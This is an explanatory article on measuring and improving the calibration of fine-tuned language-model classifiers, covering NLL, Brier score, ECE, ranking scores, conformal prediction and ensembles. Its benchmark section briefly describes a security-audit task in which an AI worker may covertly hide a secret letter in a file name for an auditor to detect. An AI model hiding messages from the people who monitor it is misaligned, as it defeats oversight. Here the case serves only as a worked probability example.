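# Calibration of fine-tuned language models used as text classifiers, and how small ensembles compare with large ones

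## How a fine-tuned language model produces class probabilities

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "allowed" or "not allowed" for a forum post. A common way to build a classifier is to fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled examples of the task. The classifier gives a probability for every class as well as a predicted class. The people who run it may need the probabilities more than the predictions, because they use them to decide which predictions to check.

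### From text to probabilities

Suppose a classifier must label the tweet "Third delay this week, but at least the coffee was free" as negative, neutral or positive. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the vector at one position takes in information from other positions, so the final vector for "free" also reflects the delay. The classifier uses these final vectors to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any number. Only the differences between logits affect the class probabilities, so adding ten to every logit does not change the probabilities.

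The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total, which makes them add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the tweet gets logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Class | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.786 |
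| Neutral | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.175 |
| Positive | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.039 |

The verdict is "negative", and the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability of the class it picks, is 79%. Doubling all three logits keeps the classes in the same order, so the verdict doesn't change, but the confidence rises to 95%. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every verdict and still differ a great deal in their probabilities.

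### Two places to find the logits

One design adds a new layer on top of the model. The layer takes a single vector $s$ that represents the whole text and computes the logits as $z = Ws + b$, where $W$ is a matrix with one row per class and $b$ is a vector with one number per class. With three classes and an $s$ of 1,024 numbers, the layer adds 3,075 weights. In BERT, which processes text in both directions, $s$ is the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. GPT-type models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text, and $s$ is usually that vector.

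Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, tested different ways of representing a document as a single vector, using a left-to-right model and patent texts in five classes. Averaging the vectors of all tokens worked about as well as using the last token's vector. A new marker at the front did much worse, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is best) of 0.30 against 0.85. This is presumably because a left-to-right model computes the marker's vector without using the text after it, so the vector is the same for every document.

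The other design adds no layer. The prompt contains a list of classes, each with a short label such as "A", "B" or "C", and an instruction to answer with the right label. A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary when it predicts the next token, so the classifier can use the logits of the label tokens. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) obtain probabilities this way from guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They apply softmax to only the logits of "safe" and "unsafe".

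*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability of the label token over the whole vocabulary. If a model gives 0.60 to "unsafe", 0.20 to "safe" and 0.20 to everything else, its confidence is 60% by this definition and 75% by that of Liu and colleagues. Fine-tuning should make the gap small, since it teaches the model to produce only labels, but comparisons of confidence across papers have to allow for it.

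The two designs have similar accuracy. Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared the best model of each kind on two patent datasets and found no statistically significant difference on either (p = 0.24 and p = 0.51). The scores of their label-generating models did depend heavily on the required answer format. On the five-class dataset, one model scored 0.75 when it had to answer with a letter code and 0.85 when it had to answer with a list in a standard data format. A practical drawback of the new layer is that it needs the model's internal vectors. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), for example, could use it only on models with openly available weights. Label-token probabilities, by contrast, are often available through a company's interface.

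### Fine-tuning and the three sets of data

During fine-tuning, the software runs each labelled text through the model and computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The loss for the coffee tweet is −ln 0.786, or 0.24, if people labelled it negative, and 3.24 if they labelled it positive. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set, often several times. The average of this loss over a dataset is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is also used to score finished classifiers.

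Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The width of $B$ is called the rank. A square matrix with 1,024 rows has about 1.05 million weights, while a rank-8 addition to it has 16,384. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained about 12 million of the 3.2 billion weights in one of their models.

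In the May 2026 revision of the paper, this model scored 0.86 on the five-class patents, while Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model that was prompted with five worked examples and not fine-tuned, scored 0.82. Newer models may now score as well as the fine-tuned one, but the difference in running cost is harder to eliminate.

Fine-tuning a classifier requires three separate sets of labelled texts. The training set is used to fit the weights. The validation set, which the model never trains on, is used to choose the learning rate, select among finished models, and decide what confidence is high enough to act on. The test set is used for a single measurement at the end. Keeping the sets separate matters even more for probabilities than for predicted labels. A model can nearly memorize its training texts, so its high confidence on them is justified but doesn't show whether its confidence on new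 texts will be. Results on a validation set that has guided many choices also look better than they should, though to a lesser degree.

The collection behind much of the evidence on ensembles has this structure. Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024), in *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification*, fine-tuned five models, from 17 million to 770 million parameters, on six datasets with LoRA. They varied the learning rate and the rank, and stored every model's predictions on the validation and test sets. Their tweet dataset, which has three classes, contains 27,485 training texts, 5,497 validation texts and 3,534 test texts. (The learning rate turned out to matter a good deal. The rank hardly mattered as long as the learning rate was low.)

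### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A model is overconfident where it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident where it is right more often. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so nobody can check it on one tweet.

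An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose two classifiers each label 900 of the same 1,000 texts correctly, one with 90% confidence on every text and the other with 99%. They are equally accurate, but the second is badly overconfident, because 99% confidence implies 10 errors and it makes 100. Conversely, a classifier that always assigns a probability of one third to each of three equally common classes is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

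Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, in two ways on 500 examples from a content-moderation dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labels gave 88.1% accuracy. Reinforcement learning, which let the model write out its reasoning and rewarded it for a correct final answer, gave 88.8%. Although the two classifiers had nearly the same accuracy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.9 percentage points for the first and 10.7 for the second.

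### A moderation queue

Such a gap matters in content moderation. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Meta has since moved towards letting AI systems enforce more of its rules, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still handle the most complex and high-stakes decisions.

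If a wrong automatic decision costs ten times as much as a human review, and reviewers are always right, a post should go to a reviewer whenever the chance of error exceeds one in ten. For a calibrated classifier, this means whenever its confidence is below 90%. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) treat the decision as a similar trade-off between costs. They choose the threshold on a held-out fifth of their training data and keep it fixed for the test.

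An overconfident classifier might give 95% confidence to 10,000 posts but be right on only 80% of them. The platform acts on all of them automatically, expecting 500 mistakes but making 2,000, which cost as much as 20,000 reviews. Having people read every post would have cost half as much. An underconfident classifier also wastes money. If it gives 80% confidence to 10,000 posts but is right on 95% of them, reviewers read all 10,000 to catch 500 errors that would have cost only as much as 5,000 reviews.

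Real classifiers are mostly overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. Several of the models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, and even the best of them had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 14.4 percentage points on users' messages and 11.4 points on chatbots' replies. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their probabilities come from label tokens. Using a new classification layer instead doesn't fix the problem by itself. Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured a gap of 9.4 points for theirs on the five-class patents, yet they suggest accepting verdicts above 90% confidence and sending those below 70% to a person, without correcting the probabilities first. That seems optimistic, because with an average gap of that size, predictions made with 90% confidence could easily be right only 80% of the time.

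### Several models, and two reasons to be unsure

An ensemble is a group of trained models whose predicted probabilities are combined, usually by averaging. If three models give the coffee tweet probabilities of 0.79, 0.55 and 0.40 for "negative", the ensemble gives 0.58. The models may differ in architecture or training settings, or only in the random numbers used to start their training. Averaging tends to improve the probabilities, partly because the models make different mistakes. The drawback is that every model has to process every text.

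An ensemble also offers a way to separate two sources of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) discuss at length in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the labels. Some readers would label the coffee tweet negative, while others would take it as a good-humoured shrug and label it neutral, and collecting more labelled tweets would not make them agree. Such disputes are common. For *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a dataset of Arabic tweets, three people independently labelled the sentiment of each tweet, and all three agreed on only 54% of the tweets. Most of the disagreements were over whether a tweet was neutral or leaned one way. For an ambiguous text, the best a classifier can do is divide its probability among the classes roughly as readers would divide their votes.

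*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared a cheap commercial model's probabilities with the share of human raters who had called each comment toxic, using a sample of 142,658 online comments that overrepresented contested ones. When the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, an average of 49% of raters agreed. The model had not been fine-tuned for the task, and the confidence of purpose-built toxicity classifiers followed the raters' disagreement better.

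Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the tweet classifier is given a paragraph from a Finnish tenancy agreement, which is unlike anything it has seen, softmax still divides 100% among negative, neutral and positive, because there is no option for "none of these". *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) points out that softmax probabilities tend to stay overconfident far from the training data, so the classifier may strongly favour one class rather than give each about a third. Training on more texts of the unfamiliar kind would reduce this uncertainty.

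Heiss and colleagues compare the two cases to a patient who sees several doctors. Either every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, or each is sure but they contradict one another. Averaging the models' predictions hides this difference. Three models that each give a probability of one third to every class produce the same average as three that each give 98% to a different class. Telling the cases apart requires looking at each model's prediction separately. Disagreement between the models then serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the uncertainty within each model's prediction as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

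These are only estimates, and the distinction between the two is less clear than their definitions imply. The coffee tweet might not be ambiguous if the classifier could also read the tweet before it, in which case some of the "irreducible" uncertainty would be reducible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect several current definitions that contradict each other. They also cite experiments, including one with an ensemble of image classifiers, in which the two estimates rose and fell almost perfectly together. If that also holds for text, there is little benefit in measuring them separately.

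The best size for an ensemble depends on running cost as well as statistics. On the tweet dataset of Pineda Arango and colleagues, the best single model had an NLL of 0.62, where lower is better. An ensemble of five had an NLL of 0.51, and an ensemble of fifty had 0.48. Five models therefore gave more than three quarters of the improvement at about a tenth of the running cost. The main question is whether a few well-chosen models, with their probabilities corrected afterwards, can give probabilities as good as those of many. Heiss and colleagues, who worked from the same stored predictions, report that five models can match or beat fifty on most of the datasets. Their full-size datasets had between 5,000 and 112,000 labelled validation texts for the correction. A moderation team may have far fewer. The calibration set in *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of when to pass posts to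 human reviewers, holds 200.

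## Measuring the quality of predicted probabilities

Suppose a classifier labels ten forum posts as allowed or not allowed, gives every prediction 95% confidence, and gets eight right. Its confidence was too high for these ten posts, where 80% would have matched its accuracy exactly. Researchers use several scores to judge how much such a mismatch matters. Some depend on the probabilities themselves, while others depend only on how the probabilities rank the texts from most to least certain, and so would be the same if every prediction had 80% confidence instead of 95%.

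### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the training loss from the previous section, averaged over *n* test texts:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the classifier gave to the true class of text $i$. A correct prediction made with probability 0.95 has a loss of −ln 0.95, or 0.051. A wrong prediction made with the same probability has a loss of −ln 0.05, or 2.996, because the true class got only 0.05. The average loss over eight such correct predictions and two such wrong ones is 0.640. If the classifier had given its predicted class 0.80 every time, the losses would have been 0.223 and 1.609, and the average 0.500.

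The Brier score uses squared differences instead of logarithms. With two classes it needs only one probability per text:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence and $o_i$ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. At 0.95 this gives (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025) / 10, or 0.1825, and at 0.80 it gives 0.16. With more classes the usual formula adds up the squared differences over all of them. Some papers use that version for two classes too, which doubles every value, so 0.1825 becomes 0.365. Anyone comparing Brier scores across papers has to check which version they use.

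Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Suppose each prediction has an 80% chance of being right and the classifier reports a confidence of *q*. The expected NLL is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest where 0.8/*q* = 0.2/(1 − *q*), at *q* = 0.8. The expected Brier score is also lowest there. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q*, which falls until *q* reaches 1, so a classifier tuned to minimize it would report certainty about everything.

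The same predicted probability is best under every proper score, but which of two bad predictions is worse can depend on the score used. The table gives both scores for the ten posts, eight of which are classified correctly in each case.

| Confidence given to all ten | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.526 | 0.170 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.170 |
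| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.183 |
| 0.999 | 1.382 | 0.200 |

Suppose a classifier is correct on 80% of a set of examples. The Brier score penalizes reported confidences of 0.70 and 0.90 equally, while the negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalizes the overconfident 0.90 more. The two scores differ further at the extremes. A confidence of 0.999 has about twice the NLL of a confidence of 0.5, but a better Brier score. Which score is more appropriate depends on the application. If someone will treat 99.9% as near certainty, the NLL seems to reflect the harm from errors better.

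The NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident predictions that disagree with the label can dominate it, even when the label is wrong. In tests by Heiss and colleagues, an ensemble of fifty models had an NLL of 0.035 on DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. If one label in a thousand were wrong, and the ensemble gave the true class of those entries a probability of 99.99%, the wrong labels alone would account for 0.009 of the NLL, about a quarter of the total. The Brier score has an upper limit, so it is less exposed to this problem.

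Neither score has a natural zero point, either. The NLL is 0.48 on tweets and 0.035 on encyclopedia entries mostly because tweets are harder to label. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, start from a known identity: for a proper score, the average loss is a calibration error plus a remainder, and the calibration error is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the loss. For the ten posts, the best recalibration changes every 0.95 to 0.80. This would remove 0.140 of the 0.640 NLL and leave 0.500. It would also remove 0.0225 of the Brier score, which is the square of the 0.15 gap, and leave 0.16.

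A classifier that could tell the easy posts from the hard ones would reduce the remainder, so not all of it comes from ambiguity in the posts. Suppose the classifier gave its predicted label a probability of 0.99 on five posts and got them all right, and a probability of 0.60 on the other five and got three right. It would still get eight out of ten right, but its NLL would fall to 0.342 and its Brier score to 0.120.

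### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the calibration part alone, in units that are easy to read. It sorts predictions into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

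All ten posts at 0.95 confidence fall into one bin, where accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE is 0.15. If their confidence were 0.80 instead, the ECE would be zero. ECE is the "average gap between confidence and accuracy" mentioned in the previous section. It has no sign, so an ECE of 0.15 could mean overconfidence, underconfidence, or some of each at different confidence levels.

A useless classifier can have an ECE of zero, like the one in the previous section that gave each of three equally common classes a probability of one third. Heiss and colleagues describe a variant that keeps a good classifier's predictions but replaces every confidence with the classifier's overall accuracy and spreads the remaining probability randomly over the other classes. The ECE is zero and the accuracy is unchanged, but the confidences no longer help identify which predictions to check. ECE is not a proper scoring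 rule, and optimizing it alone can produce such a classifier. In Heiss and colleagues' experiments, one way of correcting ensembles did well on every other score but was among the worst on ECE.

The formula above also uses only the highest probability for each text. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes it as an estimate of top-label calibration error. If a tweet classifier gives "negative" 60%, its ECE is the same whether the other 40% goes to "neutral" or to "positive". Checking the whole set of probabilities is harder, because texts would have to be grouped by several numbers at once and most groups would be nearly empty.

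For two classes, some papers, including *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), compute the error from the probability of the positive class instead of the confidence. The results can differ a lot. Suppose a classifier labels five posts "not allowed" and five "allowed", all at 80% confidence, and gets three of the first group and all five of the second right. It is right 80% of the time, so the ECE by confidence is zero. But posts with an 80% probability of breaking the rules broke them 60% of the time, and posts with a 20% probability never did, so the positive-class ECE is 0.20. A moderation team would want to know this because the classifier flags too many posts.

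### What bins and sample size do to the ECE

Researchers choose the number of bins. Heiss and colleagues use 15 of equal width. Suppose the classifier gives five of the ten posts a confidence of 0.75 and gets all of them right, and gives the other five 0.85 and gets three right. With three bins, all ten posts fall into the top one. Average confidence and accuracy there are both 0.80, so the ECE is zero, because the classifier's underconfidence on the first group cancels its overconfidence on the second. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.25 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.25.

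Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few texts and its accuracy is partly luck. Since the formula takes absolute values, good and bad luck both produce a positive gap. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every prediction 80% confidence, its true ECE is zero, but its measured ECE averages 0.097 on ten texts and about 0.010 on 1,000 texts in a single bin. The average for 1,000 texts roughly triples if a similar set spreads evenly over ten bins. Berta and colleagues therefore describe the binned ECE as biased upwards. On a test set of 1,000 texts, a difference of one percentage point in ECE between two classifiers could easily be noise.

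Ten posts are also far too few to show that the original classifier is miscalibrated. A classifier that was right 95% of the time would still get at least two of ten wrong about one time in twelve.

There are several fixes for the problems with binned expected calibration error (ECE). *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Berta and colleagues use no bins. Their method fits a recalibration on part of the test data and measures how much it lowers a suitable loss on the rest. An imperfect recalibration captures only part of the true error, so this estimate is too low on average, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. In their benchmark, which used real classifiers with simulated labels so that the true error was known, the method was the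 most accurate of five for problems with more than two classes.

According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of squared calibration error can guarantee accuracy from a finite sample without some assumption about the data, such as that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. A paper that reports an expected calibration error (ECE) should therefore also give the number of bins and test texts, and readers should treat the ECE as a rough estimate.

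### Scores that depend only on the ranking

A team that can review 500 posts a day needs the classifier's mistakes to be among its least confident predictions. It doesn't need to know whether predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% or 80% of the time. Two common scores measure how well confidence ranks mistakes below correct predictions.

The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If all ten posts have the same confidence, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the value for random guessing. In the version with five posts at 0.99 and five at 0.60, there are 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in ten of them and ties in six, so the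 AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

Heiss and colleagues use a different AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate the classes, not how well they separate correct predictions from mistakes. For each class, it is the chance that a random text of that class gets a higher probability for it than a random text of another class, and they average this over the classes. The two versions can differ widely. If the original classifier predicted each class five times, always at 0.95, and one of each five predictions was wrong, its AUROC by classes would be 0.80, while its AUROC by correctness would still be 0.5.

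The second score is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve shows a classifier's accuracy on the predictions left after removing the least confident ones, as the share removed goes from none to all. The area is the average accuracy over all these shares. Unlike AUROC by correctness, it depends on the classifier's overall accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and assigns its confidence at random has an area of about 0.95, higher than that of many less accurate classifiers whose confidence is informative.

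The next table compares the scores of four sets of probabilities for the same ten posts. Each set classifies eight of the posts correctly. In the last two rows, both mistakes are among the five less confident predictions. The last column gives the average number of classes per text that a prediction set needs to include the true class at least 90% of the time. The section on prediction sets below explains this measure.

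| Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier | AUROC (correctness) | Accuracy-rejection area | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.150 | 0.640 | 0.183 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| All at 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.342 | 0.120 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Five at 0.52, five at 0.51 | 0.285 | 0.672 | 0.239 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.5 |

Going from the first row to the second improves the first three scores and leaves the others unchanged. The third and fourth rows have identical rankings, so their last three columns are the same, even though the fourth row's probabilities are nearly useless as probabilities. Only NLL and the Brier score reflect both kinds of improvement, which is a good reason to use one of them as the main score.

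The same pattern appears in real data. Heiss and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, to an ensemble of five models on the tweet dataset. The NLL fell from 0.510 to 0.501, while the accuracy-rejection area stayed at 0.910 and the AUROC at 0.932. Temperature scaling can change the order of the texts by highest probability only when there are three or more classes, because the scaled value then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Even then, the effect is usually tiny.

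A good ranking isn't enough for the moderation rule in the previous section, which sends a post to a reviewer whenever confidence is below 90%. Under that rule, the fourth classifier in the table would send every post to a reviewer. A team could still use this classifier by finding a new threshold on labelled data, somewhere between 0.51 and 0.52, but that would be a form of calibration.

### How ties distort the accuracy-rejection curve

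When many predictions have exactly the same confidence, the accuracy-rejection curve has gaps. If a classifier labels ten posts, all with confidence 0.95, and gets eight right, a threshold can only keep all ten or reject all ten. Accuracy is 0.80 when all are kept and counts as 1 by convention when all are rejected. Joining these two points with a straight line gives an area under the curve of 0.90, while holding the curve at 0.80 until full rejection gives 0.80. The extra 0.10 comes only from how the line is drawn, because identical confidence values can't separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

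Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the choice between straight lines and steps can reverse a comparison. They tested five ways of getting a confidence value from Qwen3-32B on four datasets, covering film reviews, product searches and question topics. One, consistency sampling, asks the model for a label four times and uses the share of answers that agree. It ranked first with straight lines (area 0.808) and last with steps (0.683). It also went from first to last on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where they could test four of the methods.

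Asking the model to state its confidence also produced many ties. On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. A user had to reject 23.6% of the predictions to get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but required rejecting 39.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend that everyone draw the curve in steps. This is probably too strict between two real thresholds, since a team that wants to reject only two of five tied posts can pick two at random and gain some accuracy. In the example with five posts at 0.99 and five at 0.60, the area under the curve is 0.90 with steps, 0.95 with straight lines, and 0.94 with random picks. But straight lines cause the largest error in the final stretch, from the most confident group to full rejection, where random picking gains nothing. This error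 most benefits a method that puts most texts in its top group, which often happens when that group contains every text with four matching answers.

These models were prompted, not fine-tuned. A fine-tuned classifier's softmax probabilities rarely tie, and the one method in the study that used label-token probabilities scored 0.723 either way. Measuring confidence by counting votes could bring the problem back in a small ensemble, because five models can produce only a few different vote shares. Averaging their probabilities avoids it. The study also examined the public code of several earlier studies and found that straight-line interpolation was common, often through a general-purpose function in the scikit-learn library. Published areas for methods with many ties are therefore likely to be too high.

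### Prediction sets and conformal prediction

A classifier can return a set of classes instead of one class with a confidence. The set should contain the true class with a chosen probability, called the coverage. An obvious method adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches, say, 90%. With the ten posts at a confidence of 0.95, every set contains just the predicted class, and only eight of the ten sets contain the true one. At 0.80, every set includes both classes, so it always contains the true one but doesn't rule out either.

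To compare classifiers fairly, researchers fix the coverage and measure the average size of the prediction sets. Heiss and colleagues set a coverage target of 99% on most datasets. For the tweets, an ensemble of five models needed 2.33 of the three classes on average, and an ensemble of fifty needed 2.23. So at this coverage, even a large ensemble can seldom narrow a tweet to a single sentiment. On IMDB, which contains film reviews in two classes, the average for five models was 1.10, which means about one review in ten got both labels. If a person checks the reviews that get both labels, reducing the average from 1.2 to 1.1 halves the number to check.

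Conformal prediction is a way to choose the cut-off so that the coverage comes with a guarantee. It needs a fresh set of labelled texts that played no part in training or model selection. A simple version has these steps:

1. For each labelled text, add up the probabilities of the true class and of every class ranked above it. The total is the text's score, and it is high when the true class was far down the list.
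2. Sort the scores. With *n* texts and a target coverage of 1 − *α*, take the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the cut-off, counting from the lowest. For 200 texts and 90% coverage, this is the 181st.
3. For a new text, compute the same total for every class, as though it were the true one, and keep the classes whose total is no higher than the cut-off.

The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the labelled texts and the new text are equally likely to have come in any order. The new text's score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 181 with a probability of 181/201, just over 90%. A classifier with poor probabilities gets the same coverage, but with larger sets. For 99% coverage the method needs at least 99 labelled texts, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list.

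Random draws from one fixed collection are exchangeable, but last year's posts and next year's usually aren't, since topics and slang change. Heiss and colleagues warn that coverage can then fail badly, and they list weaknesses that remain even when the data are exchangeable. The guarantee is an average over all the labelled sets that someone might have drawn. With 200 texts and a 90% target, the real coverage varies between labelled sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a team could have 87% coverage without knowing it. The guarantee is also an average over texts, so full coverage of easy texts can offset frequent misses on hard ones.

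### Smaller sets from untruthful probabilities

Heiss and colleagues constructed an example with 100 classes in which this averaging makes a classifier that reports false probabilities look better than one that reports the true ones. Four fifths of the inputs are easy, with class 0 correct 90% of the time and class 1 the other 10%. For the remaining fifth, which are hard, 45 classes each have a 2% chance of being correct, and the other 55 classes share the last 10%.

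With a 90% coverage target, a classifier that outputs these true probabilities returns one class for an easy input and 45 for a hard one. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 45 = 9.8 classes.

A second classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. On the 80% of inputs that are easy, they are too spread out: 50% for class 0, 40% for class 1 and 10% for class 2. Its prediction sets for these inputs contain two classes and always include the true one. On the 20% that are hard, the classifier is overconfident. It gives 3.6% to each of 25 classes, and its sets contain those 25 but include the true class only half the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%, again 90%. The average set size is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 25, or 6.6 classes.

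| | Truthful | Untruthful |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on easy inputs | 90% | 100% |
| Coverage on hard inputs | 90% | 50% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Average set size | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Expected NLL | 1.09 | 1.57 |

The untruthful classifier is clearly better on coverage and set size but clearly worse on NLL. Because NLL is a strictly proper score, no false probabilities could have scored better than the true ones. The example is artificial, but a classifier can make the same tradeoff in practice whenever a dataset mixes many easy texts with a few hard ones. A reduction in set size is good evidence of better probabilities only if the NLL also falls, or if a separate check shows that coverage on hard texts has not dropped.

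### Tests with known true probabilities

Ordinary datasets give each text one label but not the true probability of that label. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating short texts from rules that set the true probability exactly. The texts imitate security audits, credit reviews of companies and reports on submitted papers.

In the security audits, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter at a fixed place in a file name that otherwise consists of random letters. The chance that it did is one half. Suppose the auditor knows that the secret is one of eight letters, and the letter at that place is among the eight. A worker hiding the secret would produce this particular letter with a probability of 1/8, and a random name would contain it with a probability of 1/26. The probability that the worker hid the secret is therefore

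$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.765$$

A classifier that says 95% here is wrong by a known amount, whatever the label turns out to be. Dai and colleagues measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true probability *p* and a reported probability *q*, it is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Averaged over texts, the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities equals the classifier's expected NLL minus that of the true probabilities. This difference is the loss that a better classifier could avoid. If each of the ten forum posts had an 80% chance of being labelled correctly, the predictions at 0.95 would have a KL divergence of 0.140 and those at 0.80 would have none. If instead five posts were certain to be labelled correctly and five had a 60% chance, the predictions at 0.80 would still be perfectly calibrated, but they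 would have an avoidable loss of 0.164 because they treat different posts alike. On real data, the ECE misses this loss, and the NLL includes it but does not show its size.

Known probabilities also let researchers test the calibration scores themselves. Dai and colleagues used a stricter variant of the ECE, which takes the largest error in any bin of any of about 50 groups of cases. They applied it to the true probabilities, whose error is zero by definition, so any positive estimate must come from the upward bias of binned scores. The estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried and shrank as the sample grew.

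The paper's comparison of models is less relevant to fine-tuned classifiers, since all 16 models got 25 labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest KL divergence on the paper reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks. A single report of 0% for something that happens makes the average score infinite, so the paper moves all reported probabilities into the range from 0.001 to 0.999. This affected 1,149 of 42,300 probabilities, 731 of them from DeepSeek V4 Flash. With a lower limit of 0.0001, the largest possible penalty for a mistake would have been 9.2 instead of 6.9, and that model's score could have been noticeably worse. Any NLL computed from probabilities that software has rounded or clipped can depend on the limit in the same way.

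All the texts in the benchmark come from fixed templates and have two possible labels. That makes it better suited to testing scores than to predicting how well a classifier will do on tweets.

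## What fine-tuning does to a classifier's confidence

If training goes on long enough, a classifier's negative log-likelihood (NLL) on new texts often falls and then rises again, while its accuracy hardly changes. By the end, it may make the same mistakes as before but with much higher confidence. This happens because the training loss no longer penalizes high confidence once the model classifies its training texts correctly.

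### Why confidence keeps growing

The training loss is also known as cross-entropy. Its slope with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Each training step pushes the logits in the direction that lowers the loss. If the true class has a probability of 0.70, the slope for its logit is −0.30, so the step pushes that logit up fairly hard. At 0.99 the slope is only −0.01, but it never reaches zero, because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly one. On a correctly classified text, larger logits always lower the loss a little further.

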